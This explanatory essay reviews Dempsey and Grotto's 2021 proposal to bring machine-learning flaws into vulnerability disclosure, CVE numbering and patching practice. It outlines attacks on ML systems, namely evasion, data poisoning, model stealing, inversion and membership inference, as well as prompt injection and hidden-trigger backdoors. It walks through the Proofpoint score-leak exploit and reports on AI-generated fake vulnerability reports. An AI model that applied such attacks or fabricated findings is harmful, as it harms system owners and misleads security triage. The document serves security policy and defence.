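# Dempsey and Grotto's 2021 Proposal to Extend Vulnerability Disclosure to AI and Machine Learning Systems

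## The 2021 paper and the software security practice it draws on

*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, by James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto, is a working paper on cybersecurity policy published on 10 November 2021. Grotto was the director of Stanford University's Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance, and Dempsey was a senior policy adviser there. They discuss what should happen when an outsider finds a way to attack a program built with machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules. They write mainly for the US federal government. Seven of their recommendations are addressed to named agencies, four of them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's information security standards and supported the research with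 an award.

Dempsey and Grotto argue that AI models are software, so the practices by which organisations receive, track and handle reports of software flaws already cover weaknesses in them. But they say the policies behind those practices should mention AI expressly, because the people who wrote them often did not have AI in mind and policymakers tend to treat it as a separate subject. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a week later, Dempsey (2021) called this a dilemma, because if the policies already cover AI, nobody should need to say so, but if nobody does, many readers may not realise it. Dempsey and Grotto recommended express mention as a stopgap, until people come to see AI models as one more type of software. They deal only with deliberate attacks, not accidental failures of AI systems.

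### How a software flaw gets reported and fixed

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that lets someone violate its security policy, whether stated or implied. For example, a login page that lets in unauthorized users has a vulnerability even if no written policy forbids such access. Coding mistakes are the familiar cause, but *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) also includes poor configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems.

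Outsiders find many of these weaknesses. If a finder publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw at the same time as users, who have no patch to install. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder tells the vendor first and delays publication so that the vendor can fix the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has brokered disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

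In an ordinary case from 2026, Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research found a flaw in curl, a free program that many other programs use to move data over the internet. The flaw was classed as "insufficiently protected credentials", meaning that curl did not guard login details well enough. curl's maintainers received the report through HackerOne, a website that passes on such reports privately. They then had to confirm the flaw and decide how urgent it was, and they rated its severity "Low". Stefan Eissing wrote the fix, and version 8.20.0 was the last release to contain the flaw. The public notice credits both Rogers and Eissing, according to OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 8926*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. The maintainers did not control the last phase, deployment. Everyone who runs curl has to install the new version, and until they do, the published notice is as useful to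 an attacker as it is to them.

Finders and vendors most often have to bargain over the embargo, the waiting period between report and publication. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives current advice on it in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. CISA advises vendors to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to show the finder the fix so the finder can check that it works. Long embargoes do not necessarily make anyone safer, because a malicious actor may discover the same flaw independently, and a leak becomes more likely as more parties learn of it. CISA also warns against silent fixes, in which the vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because users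 are far less likely to install an update when nobody has told them what it is for.

Probing another party's computers without permission can break the law, in the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so finders need some assurance before they begin. This is one reason organisations publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which set rules for receiving flaw reports and often give finders permission to test the organisation's systems. A policy typically lists the systems that finders may probe, gives an address for reports and states how long finders should wait before they publish. It also forbids certain techniques, such as copying or deleting data or knocking a service offline. Some organisations also pay for reports, through programmes called bug bounties. The Pentagon launched the US government's first one in 2016. Companies had been nervous about what strangers might find,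 but by the time Dempsey and Grotto wrote, disclosure policies were widespread in the private sector and mandatory for federal agencies.

### Numbers, scores and the national database

The curl flaw has the CVE ID CVE-2026-8926. A CVE ID is the unique number that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program gives to a publicly disclosed vulnerability. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, runs the program with US government money. It has delegated most of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations that may assign CVE IDs within a set scope, often their own products.

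The number lets a vendor, a customer and the maker of a scanning tool know that they are referring to the same flaw. Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a machine. A simple lookup ties that version to CVE-2017-9788, and the owner knows to update. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability on a scale that runs up to 10. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, adds analysis to the CVE records, such as severity scores and lists of affected products.

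The National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have a CVE ID. When a US security regulation or a contract calls for patching "all known vulnerabilities", people usually read "known" as "listed in the database". A real flaw without a CVE ID can therefore fall outside the work that most security teams do. Misconfigured file permissions are a common example in ordinary software. Whether ML flaws can have CVE IDs at all is a harder question, and Dempsey and Grotto did not want to wait for an answer.

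### Managing a vulnerability once it is known

Disclosure is one part of vulnerability management, the process of finding, analysing, prioritising and responding to vulnerabilities. Dempsey and Grotto compare a five-step scheme from the Department of Homeland Security with a six-step scheme from an international forum of incident response teams, and conclude that both consist essentially of discovery, analysis and response.

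The response can take two forms. Remediation removes the vulnerability, for example by a patch or by retiring the system. Mitigation leaves it in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Another curl flaw, CVE-2025-13034, shows the difference. According to the record in the vulnerability database GCVE, curl could skip a check on a server's identity, and so fail to detect an impostor, but only with a particular combination of software components and only if the user had also switched off the standard certificate check. Installing a corrected version is remediation. Switching the standard check back on is mitigation, because the faulty code is still there but an impostor now has to get past that check too. Other mitigations are cruder, such as filtering the traffic that reaches a vulnerable machine or isolating its part of the network. For ordinary software, mitigation is mostly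 a stopgap until a patch arrives, but for ML there is often no patch to wait for.

Either response takes staff, because a report protects nobody until someone reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, writes and tests a fix, and tells customers. Dempsey and Grotto complain that some organisations open a disclosure or bounty programme without the resources to do this. The finder's waiting period can then run out and the flaw become public before a fix is available, and the organisation can no longer claim it didn't know. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has alleged in several cases that lacking an adequate process for handling researchers' reports is an unreasonable security practice. Dempsey and Grotto cite two of its complaints, against the phone maker HTC America in 2013 and the camera maker TRENDnet in 2014. CISA advises vendors to keep flaw reports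 away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or undervalue them, or disclose them by accident.

The National Vulnerability Database has since had the same problem on a national scale. In 2021 Dempsey and Grotto wrote that about 18,000 new CVEs were added each year. NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has therefore analysed only the records that meet its priority criteria. It lists the rest without added detail, and it moved most of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled".

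The inflow has sped up since then, largely because researchers now use AI to search for flaws. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reported more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported on 18 November that the year's total had already exceeded that forecast. Sending ML flaws through the same channels, as Dempsey and Grotto propose, would now add them to a queue several times longer than it was when they wrote.

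### Five ways to attack a machine learning system

Dempsey and Grotto describe five types of attack that exploit how machine learning works. They say AI systems also have all the usual software flaws.

In *evasion*, the attacker changes an input, often in a way a person would not notice, so that a trained model gives the wrong output. One team changed a single pixel per image and reported that three image-recognition networks misclassified 69%, 72% and 64% of the images tested.

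*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data the model learns from so that its later predictions go wrong. The paper's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began sending racist tweets within hours of its launch.

In *model stealing*, an attacker needs only ordinary use of a model to send it queries and build a copy from the answers. The copy may be valuable in itself, and the attacker can also use it to search privately for inputs that will fool the original.

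In *model inversion*, an attacker uses a model to reconstruct its private training data or to produce new images that expose the same sensitive attributes.

*Membership inference* reveals only whether a given record was in the training data. Even that can be damaging if, for example, the data came from one clinic's patients. Researchers have done this to models built with Amazon's and Google's commercial services, using queries alone.

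Academics had produced most of this knowledge in laboratories, in more than 1,900 articles between 2014 and 2019 by one count. Dempsey and Grotto wanted to show that the danger was practical, and they cite three successful attacks "in the wild". One is the attack on Tay. In another, Keen Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, compromised a Tesla's autopilot in a test on a closed road. In the third, researchers got malicious files past an AI-based antivirus product by appending text strings from a popular video game, which the product had learned to treat as harmless. The attackers in two of the three cases were researchers, so the examples show that such attacks work on real products but give little evidence of how often criminals used them in 2021. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who build ML systems, provides more direct evidence that evasion and poisoning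 attacks occurred in practice.

### How prepared organisations were

Dempsey and Grotto wrote that "too many organizations adopting AI/ML systems are oblivious to their vulnerabilities", and they called this lack of awareness the threshold problem. Their main evidence was a Microsoft survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), which was already over a year old when they wrote. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer of ML models and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, and reported that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems.

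That figure needs a small correction because it apparently counts three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer as unprepared. In the detailed findings, 22 organisations said they lacked the tools and three said they secured their systems. The sample also left out start-ups and consisted mostly of American and European organisations. But 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where one would expect better preparation than average, so the sample probably makes organisations in general look better prepared than they are.

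Kumar and colleagues found in their interviews that only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on ML, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, busy with fraudulent emails and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the free toolkits that large companies provide for building models had already been tested against attack, and customers of ready-made ML services expected the provider to take care of it. Kumar and colleagues also listed what a response team would lack during an attack, including a way to track and score ML vulnerabilities as CVE and CVSS do for software. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), whose interviews were inspired by the Microsoft survey, cites a separate study of 72 participants, which also concluded that ML practitioners had little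 awareness of security threats, because they put functionality first.

All of this supports the claim that the people who run AI systems are unaware of the danger. Dempsey and Grotto also argue, without offering data, that disclosure policies would fix this, because reports about systems in actual use would show the people who run them that the danger applies to their own systems.

Dempsey and Grotto acknowledge that the idea of borrowing from software security was not new. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, had urged AI researchers to adopt best practices from fields with more experience of dangerous knowledge, including computer security. Its list of measures to "explore and potentially implement" included responsible disclosure (an older term for coordinated disclosure) of AI vulnerabilities.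 Dempsey and Grotto turned this item for further research into a recommendation and attached it to particular federal policies.

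## Whether a machine learning flaw counts as a vulnerability and can be numbered

Dempsey and Grotto argue that existing vulnerability policies already cover ML flaws. AI models are software, and every type of attack on ML harms at least one of the three properties that computer security protects: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they are not entitled to), integrity (nobody can corrupt the data or the results) and availability (the system works when people need it). The weaknesses behind these attacks are therefore vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability policy applies to them even if it doesn't mention AI.

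### Testing the argument

Models are clearly software, since a trained model is a file that a computer loads and runs, but their flaws can be harder to recognise than flaws in ordinary code. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that everyone expects ML systems to make mistakes. A spam filter that lets one bad message through is working normally, and even thousands of missed messages may only call for new training data. The finder of an ML flaw therefore has to show more than a wrong output, and a report about the spam filter becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past it.

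The three properties are a standard account of security, and the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability refers to them. Spring and colleagues note that some standards bodies list further properties, such as non-repudiation, which means that people cannot later deny what they did. With a longer list, more flaws would count as security flaws, so adding properties doesn't weaken the argument.

Attacks that violate confidentiality are easy to identify. Model inversion and membership inference expose training data, and model stealing exposes the model itself. Data poisoning and evasion harm integrity because they make the system return wrong results. One could object that evasion corrupts nothing, since the model processes a strange input exactly as it processes any other. Spring and colleagues suggest answering this objection by treating the error rate the operator will accept as part of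 the security policy. For example, if a filter may miss one message in a hundred, an attacker who can make it miss every message has violated that policy. They admit that security analysts find it hard to reason about probabilistic policies.

The argument is weakest on availability. Dempsey and Grotto say that an attack can destroy trust in a system's outputs, and that the operator may then have to take the system offline. But in that case the operator makes the system unavailable, and any sufficiently embarrassing defect could lead to the same decision. If lost trust counted as a loss of availability, almost every serious failure of an AI system would be a security problem, including failures with no attacker.

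The argument doesn't need this step, because an attack needs to harm only one property and the attacks in question already harm integrity. Attackers can also make an ML system unavailable more directly. Dempsey and Grotto mention using ransomware to lock a store of training data. Cattell and colleagues cite DeepSloth, an attack on models that save computing time by stopping early when an input is easy. The attacker sends inputs that prevent the early stop, and enough of them can exhaust the service's capacity.

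### Naming AI without separating it

Dempsey and Grotto want policies to mention AI explicitly for now, but they oppose a separate body of AI security policy. They would presume that AI risks are extensions of other digital risks unless someone proves otherwise, and would write new rules only to fill gaps. They accept that AI is unusual in some ways. For example, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the output of a neural network that nobody can explain. But they don't think this should exempt neural networks from accountability rules.

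Dempsey and Grotto's best reason for treating AI flaws alongside other security flaws is that an attack can involve both AI and conventional systems. An intruder can use an ordinary break-in to reach training data and poison it. An attacker can also use an AI component to compromise a system that isn't considered AI. A security team that left AI to someone else would see only part of either attack.

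If some policies mention AI explicitly, readers may infer that the others exclude it. Dempsey and Grotto therefore ask policymakers to state that a policy that doesn't mention AI does not thereby exclude it, even if other policies mention it. This is clumsy, but without such a statement, every agency would have to work out for itself that "information system" includes a trained model.

### Sunglasses and biased output

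In an example from a 2023 expert workshop, a face recognition system no longer recognises someone who puts on sunglasses. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on what the system is for. If it unlocks a door, the wearer stays outside and no security policy has failed, but if it searches a crowd for people on a watch list, anyone on the list can avoid detection by wearing sunglasses.

Spring and colleagues point out that vulnerabilities depend on a system's surroundings. Stickers on stop signs, for example, were not a problem for ML until there were self-driving cars. Their example closest to the sunglasses is a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used person detectors. Cattell and colleagues recount a simpler disguise, in which US Marines got past a model monitoring camera footage by hiding in a large box. They use the story to explain that many vendors give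 subtle, mathematically designed disguises a low priority because attackers usually have something easier to try.

Dempsey and Grotto deal only with intentional attacks, but a flaw that causes failures by accident can still be in scope. A watch-list camera fails in the same way whether a person wears sunglasses to evade it or because the day is bright. Since a vulnerability is a weakness that *lets* someone violate a security policy, the camera has one even if nobody has yet exploited it on purpose.

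The limit excludes biased output that harms people without anyone exploiting it. For example, investigative journalists revealed that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants, but no attacker was involved. Dempsey and Grotto call unintentional failures "a separate question", though they mention that Twitter had recently offered rewards for finding bias in one of its algorithms. Spring and colleagues also leave out fairness, because security specialists do not usually consider it their subject.

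Cattell and colleagues think such problems need a disclosure process too, and that the existing one cannot handle them without substantial changes. They propose a broader term, *flaw*, for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The vendor would publish the intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes the model. The intent would include measurable targets, for example that a malware detector wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. The scope would list known problems that the vendor does not expect to fix within a year. Anyone who found behaviour that contradicts the card would report it, and software would automatically check whether it can be reproduced.

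An independent panel would settle disputes, which Cattell and colleagues expect to be common. A finder can make a fair model look biased by choosing examples selectively, and a vendor can dismiss a valid report by citing private data. The panel could examine that data in confidence. But it would judge reports against the vendor's own card, so a vendor could protect itself by promising less in the card. Cattell and colleagues note that the French company Mistral released a base model, meant for others to build on, with a card too sparse for their process.

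For security flaws, Dempsey and Grotto's limit has the advantage of using existing procedures, whereas Cattell and colleagues' broader proposal requires a new institution. The broader proposal fits better for bias with no attacker, where the argument from confidentiality, integrity and availability helps little. Some flaws belong under both. A security camera that often misses people of one ethnic group is unfair to people it should protect, and an attacker could exploit the weakness by recruiting from that group.

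### Who answers for an algorithm

Even if an ML flaw is a vulnerability, it may not be possible to give it a CVE ID. In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues considered numbering flaws first in algorithms (general procedures for training models) and then in model objects (individual trained models).

Spring and colleagues chose gradient descent as the algorithm to examine. It is the standard way to train a neural network and reduces the network's errors through many small adjustments. CERT/CC had already published a warning, as VU#425163, that attackers can make classifiers trained this way misclassify inputs arbitrarily. Spring and colleagues checked the warning against the 2020 rules for CVE Numbering Authorities and concluded that it seemed to deserve a CVE ID. Under those rules, a single ID should cover every affected product, because nobody knows how to train a model securely with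 gradient descent. CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5, was a precedent.

MD5, however, has a standards body that maintains its specification. Gradient descent, which has been used to train neural networks since the late 1980s, has no vendor that could receive a report or issue a corrected version. Several of the authors and several CERT/CC analysts preferred to treat the problem as a category of weakness, like "buffer overflow", rather than a single vulnerability. They were also worried because many organisations require staff to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE ID, and this one had no fix.

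A model object is easier to number because it has a version, may stay in use for years and, in Dempsey and Grotto's summary, usually has an identifiable owner. Spring and colleagues, however, could not settle who, if anyone, owns an algorithm in the relevant sense. They also note that developers copy and adapt published models so freely that nobody has a list of the products that contain them.

They imagined assigning a CVE ID for the T-shirt pattern to the detectors it fools. Users could then get specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that works in infrared is much harder to make than a printed shirt. But every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every model would have an open CVE ID from the day of its release. CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID login, may be a real example. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine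 learning models" but has not published the details.

Severity scores caused more trouble. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can be used for almost anything. To score the gradient descent flaw, Spring and colleagues assumed that someone had used gradient descent to train the software that steers a car. An attacker could work over a network, with little difficulty, without a login or any action by the user. The attack could spread from the model to the whole car and cause a crash, which is a severe loss of integrity and availability. Even with no harm to confidentiality, the score was 10.0, the maximum. Most flaws in model objects would presumably score above 9. If nearly every ML flaw is "critical", the score is no longer useful for deciding which to deal with first. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was at fault, as it had already drawn complaints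 from people who work on medical devices and robots.

They made no final recommendation for or against CVE IDs.

### The Proofpoint flaw

CVE-2019-20634 covers an attack on the machine learning in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter, in versions up to 8 September 2019. Cattell and colleagues describe it as the first CVE issued for a problem caused by a machine learning model.

The filter revealed the exact score its model gave each message, and Proofpoint had not limited how many scores an outsider could collect. With enough messages and scores, an attacker could copy the model and use the copy to find messages that the original would let through. Proofpoint responded by reducing the information the filter gave out. This only mitigated the flaw, because an attacker can in principle still copy a model from less detailed answers, although it takes many more of them.

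The flaw fits the argument from confidentiality, integrity and availability well, because the attacker first learns what the model has learned and then makes the filter return wrong results. It was also easy to number, because one company owned the product, knew which versions were affected and could address the flaw. The antivirus product that researchers fooled with strings from a video game also had an owner, but its flaw received a CERT/CC note and no CVE ID. Cattell and colleagues class that flaw as a failure of model design, which all models of a similar type share and which better training data would not fix.

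Dempsey and Grotto cite the Proofpoint record as one of several CVE IDs already assigned to "ML-related vulnerabilities". The others are weaker evidence that flaws in machine learning itself can be numbered. One concerns TensorFlow, a library for building models, and another affected IBM's Watson service through netty, a networking library. Spring and colleagues point out that assigning CVE IDs to ordinary programming mistakes in ML software was never difficult.

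Dempsey and Grotto were uncertain whether either CVE or CVSS could accommodate ML flaws. They thought assigning CVE IDs was more feasible than CVSS scoring, because any CVE Numbering Authority could already issue IDs. They did not want disclosure to wait for either system, and suggested that the government look into managing AI flaws without numbers. The Proofpoint case supports this suggestion, because withholding the email scores would have protected customers just as well if the flaw had never had a number.

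### The CVE program's position since then

The CVE program later set up a working group on AI. In January 2025, the group was drafting a position on CVE IDs for AI flaws, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program. The group had asked its members which cases they would number, and the CVE Program (2025) called the results "surprisingly mixed". By October, the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, according to that month's minutes (CVE Board, 2025). The draft covers flaws such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The group's main finding was that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

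*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues for the same division in more detail. It proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE ID. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost no attack passes either test. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text to its database without checking it, an attacker can extract private records, but the fault lies with the website because the database is working as designed. Similarly, NVIDIA says the application around a model should control who can query it and detect malicious inputs. It makes one exception, for models that someone has deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger produces a chosen behaviour, because such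 a model is a distinct file that users can identify and remove.

NVIDIA's second test is more convincing. Users cannot decide which model to replace from a number that only repeats that models are open to evasion, a problem Spring and colleagues had foreseen. The database comparison is weaker. Programmers know how to check text before it reaches a database, but nobody has an equally reliable way to screen out inputs designed to fool a model, so blaming the application does not produce a fix. It is also odd to say that a vision model is working as designed when it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Still, NVIDIA's position is compatible with Dempsey and Grotto's, because a finder can report a flaw to an application's maker whether or not the model inside has a number. The Proofpoint flaw would qualify under both positions.

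Existing CVE records can help show how common each kind of flaw is. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, in the AI supply chain, and involving adversarial attacks on AI. A bug in TensorFlow would presumably belong in the supply chain group and the Proofpoint flaw in the adversarial one. Counting the two together, as Dempsey and Grotto did, makes the CVE system look better prepared for ML than it is.

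### An overloaded system

While the working group debated flaws in AI, reports of ordinary software bugs found *by* AI overwhelmed the program. Google's analysts counted 5,045 disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). By mid-November, the total for 2026 was more than twice the 2025 total of 48,171 reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

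The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on the problem on 30 July, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they now received at least ten times as many reports as before. The worst bottleneck was triage, which means checking which reports are real and which are urgent. Obvious nonsense had become rarer, but false reports now looked professional and took longer to disprove. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security objected to talk of an apocalypse, since CVE is only a naming system and few of the flaws it names need urgent action. The forum reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the program.

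The security company JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVEs from one online code repository described flaws invented by AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. They still reached the National Vulnerability Database, and one of the 55 had a severity score of 10. A system that can admit nonexistent flaws in ordinary code, where a checker can read the code and run the attack, is poorly placed to judge claims about the statistical behaviour of a model.

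The program has responded partly by bringing in the companies whose models find the bugs. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary status as CVE Numbering Authorities. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for six months before a review and requires a person to validate each finding. The companies may not number flaws in the products of a supplier that is a CVE Numbering Authority. Other suppliers have 72 hours to arrange a number elsewhere before the AI company may assign one. The pilot covers flaws that AI finds in other software, so it does not settle whether flaws in the companies' own models can have CVE IDs.

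People inside the program disagree about whether it can keep up. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads vulnerability response at CISA, told the Black Hat security conference in August that the program "will find a way to scale". At another conference the next day, Katie Noble, a member of the program's board, said, "I don't think it is capable of keeping up at this point."

The National Vulnerability Database is under the same strain. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August how to modernise the database for AI-powered research. NIST now analyses only priority records, so a CVE ID is less likely to come with NIST's analysis than it was in 2021. This strengthens Dempsey and Grotto's case that disclosure of ML flaws should not wait for CVE IDs.

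## What disclosure is for when a flaw cannot be fixed

Delaying publication of an ordinary software flaw gives the vendor time to repair it. Dempsey and Grotto concede that many ML flaws differ in an important way because nobody knows how to repair them. The vendor may be no closer to a fix "no matter how long the researcher holds off publication".

Promising fixes have failed before. Researchers proposed defensive distillation, a training method meant to make neural networks harder to fool. Other researchers then developed three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

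### The same 90-day wait for two flaws

Dempsey and Grotto do not say how long a finder should wait, but suppose the finder agrees to 90 days.

In the first case, a bug in a library for building models lets a malformed file crash any program that uses the library. The maintainers reproduce the crash in the first week and trace it to a few lines of code. By day 60 they have tested a corrected version and released it with a notice. Users have another month to install it before the finder publishes the technical details on day 90. Someone who reads those details can then harm only the users who have not updated.

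In the second case, the flaw is in an image classifier that security cameras use to spot intruders, and the finder can alter an image so that the classifier misses the person in it. The vendor reproduces the error within a day but finds no faulty line of code. It spends several weeks retraining the model on altered images. The new model classifies the finder's examples correctly, but it makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and slightly different alterations still fool it. On day 90 the finder publishes. Attackers now know about the flaw, the vendor has no fix, and customers have trusted their cameras for three months without a warning. Other vendors' classifiers may well have the same flaw, and nobody has told those vendors.

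The vendor could have used the time to help customers mitigate the flaw, for example by advising them to add a motion sensor or have a guard check the footage. But customers can't do either until they hear about the flaw, and this advice takes much less than 90 days to prepare. When a flaw has no fix, warning customers after a short wait would probably protect people better than keeping the flaw secret for 90 days.

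### Mitigating, withdrawing and presuming the worst

Dempsey and Grotto conclude that organisations will have to mitigate ML flaws more often than they remediate them. They also expect many more cases in which the best course is not to deploy a model, or to withdraw it until there is reason to trust its security. For that decision, they cite an "AI Suitability Test" proposed by Marcus Comiter, who wrote a 2019 report on attacks against AI. An organisation would weigh the application's value, its vulnerability, the harm from a successful attack, what it would lose by going without AI, and the alternatives. It might then let the system act alone, require human oversight or not use it.

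By 2021 several American cities and states had banned or limited police use of face recognition because of inaccuracy and bias. Dempsey and Grotto wanted security to count in such decisions too. They thought US legislators were unlikely to ban private companies from deploying vulnerable AI. But they noted that negligence and product liability law may push a vendor to change or remove a product after someone reports a flaw in it, at least where harm is foreseeable. A report can therefore be useful even if the vendor cannot patch the flaw.

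Dempsey and Grotto also ask whether anyone should wait for a report. If many models share the same flaws and some of those flaws have no known fix, developers and users could presume that every model is vulnerable. They are reluctant to rule out machine learning in safety-critical work, but they say risk assessments should lean towards presuming the model is vulnerable.

A customer who already presumes that a classifier is open to evasion needs to know how much effort an attack takes, whether it works in front of a real camera, and which mitigations reduce the damage. A report that only confirms that the classifier can be evaded gives the customer no new information.

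### Openness and secrecy

Outsiders often cannot tell which algorithm a product uses, or even which of its functions rely on AI. They have to test it without this information, so they may miss flaws. However, the same information helps attackers. For example, if a vendor names its training data, customers can better judge how reliable the model is, but attackers learn which data to poison. Limits on the number of queries make a model harder to steal, but also harder to test for bias.

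Dempsey and Grotto say that openness and security can reinforce each other, but they offer no rule for when they conflict. A vulnerability disclosure policy could ease some of these conflicts, because a vendor can give approved testers information and query allowances that it denies to the public. This helps customers less, since they also need to judge the model but are too numerous to be trusted with secrets.

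### Lohn and Hoffman's four differences

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) examined how disclosure practices would have to change. They found that ML flaws tend to be harder to patch, that many ML systems are inherently vulnerable, that a flaw may affect only one user's model, and that demonstration attacks are less useful to real attackers. They acknowledged exceptions to all four findings.

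Their main example of a poor patch is the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle alterations. The winner's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. It also needed extra training on more than a billion images, and altered images still fooled it more than half the time. Sometimes a vendor decides that retraining costs too much. For example, OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but did not consider it critical enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining.

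Bad patches also occur outside ML. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose fixes came slowly and made computers slower. They also compare ML systems to old software that its vendor no longer supports. In both cases the user carries the risk. The 2017 WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because it still relied on Windows XP systems, which had no patch available. With ML, a user may be right to refuse a patch, because protection against one attack can make another easier. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier for them to make a tank appear where there is none.

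Lohn and Hoffman also describe how the presumption of vulnerability could backfire. The British government does not disclose flaws it finds in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no security benefit in fixing one flaw among many. The same reasoning could keep flaws in many ML systems secret, leaving users unaware of the risk. Flaws are therefore still worth reporting, even though the presumption of vulnerability is a reason to use models cautiously.

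Some models adapt to their owners, so a flaw may affect only one user. An image that fools the face recognition on one phone may not fool another phone of the same make. With ordinary software, a security team can check the installed version to see whether it is vulnerable, but this doesn't work if every copy of the model is slightly different. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want disclosures to include working demonstrations more often, so that users can test their own systems. They consider this fairly safe because attacks on ML often fail outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher may fail to hide it if the camera captures even one frame from the wrong angle.

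Lohn and Hoffman's most important recommendation is that people who find flaws should inform users and their security teams as well as vendors. If the vendor cannot fix the flaw, the user has to decide what to do about it. Someone who learns that a phone's face recognition is easy to fool can switch it off or keep sensitive data off the phone. But a warning to all users also reaches attackers. That matters less when a flaw has no patch, because the flaw would have to stay secret for as long as the product lasts.

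### The 2022 workshop

In July 2022, CSET and the Stanford program where Dempsey and Grotto worked brought together specialists from industry, universities, law and government. Dempsey helped organise the meeting and, with 16 others, wrote the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023). They agree with Lohn and Hoffman that patches may require costly retraining and can make a model worse at its ordinary work, and that a flaw may be confined to one version of a model. They add that a flaw may be short-lived because some organisations constantly retrain their models on new data, which might remove a reported flaw within 90 days without anyone having set out to fix it.

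Musser and colleagues list two further differences. ML flaws arise from the interaction between training data and the training algorithm, so developers struggle to predict them before training and cannot test every possible input afterwards. It is also often unclear what counts as a vulnerability, as in the sunglasses example.

Despite these differences, the participants thought existing practices, including coordinated disclosure, were probably broad enough for many AI flaws. They did not think AI justified a separate set of processes, and they urged organisations to experiment with extending the existing ones. They also warned against simply giving the work to existing security teams, who would need training and more resources.

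This supports Dempsey and Grotto's position but does not independently confirm it, because the three publications come largely from one circle of specialists. Lohn and Jonathan Spring, who had studied CVE IDs for ML, helped Dempsey organise the workshop, and Lohn and Hoffman had thanked Dempsey and Spring for comments on their brief.

Workshop participants were more cautious than Dempsey and Grotto about withdrawing systems. Musser and colleagues note that removing a model from a complex system can have unpredictable effects, and they expect organisations to leave more systems running with known flaws. Participants disagreed about how much to tell the public. Many insisted that transparency should not mean publishing every vulnerability. Participants widely supported a lower standard of generally telling people when a model is used on them in a high-risk setting such as credit or health care.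 Many also wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs, such as accepting weaker security for better performance.

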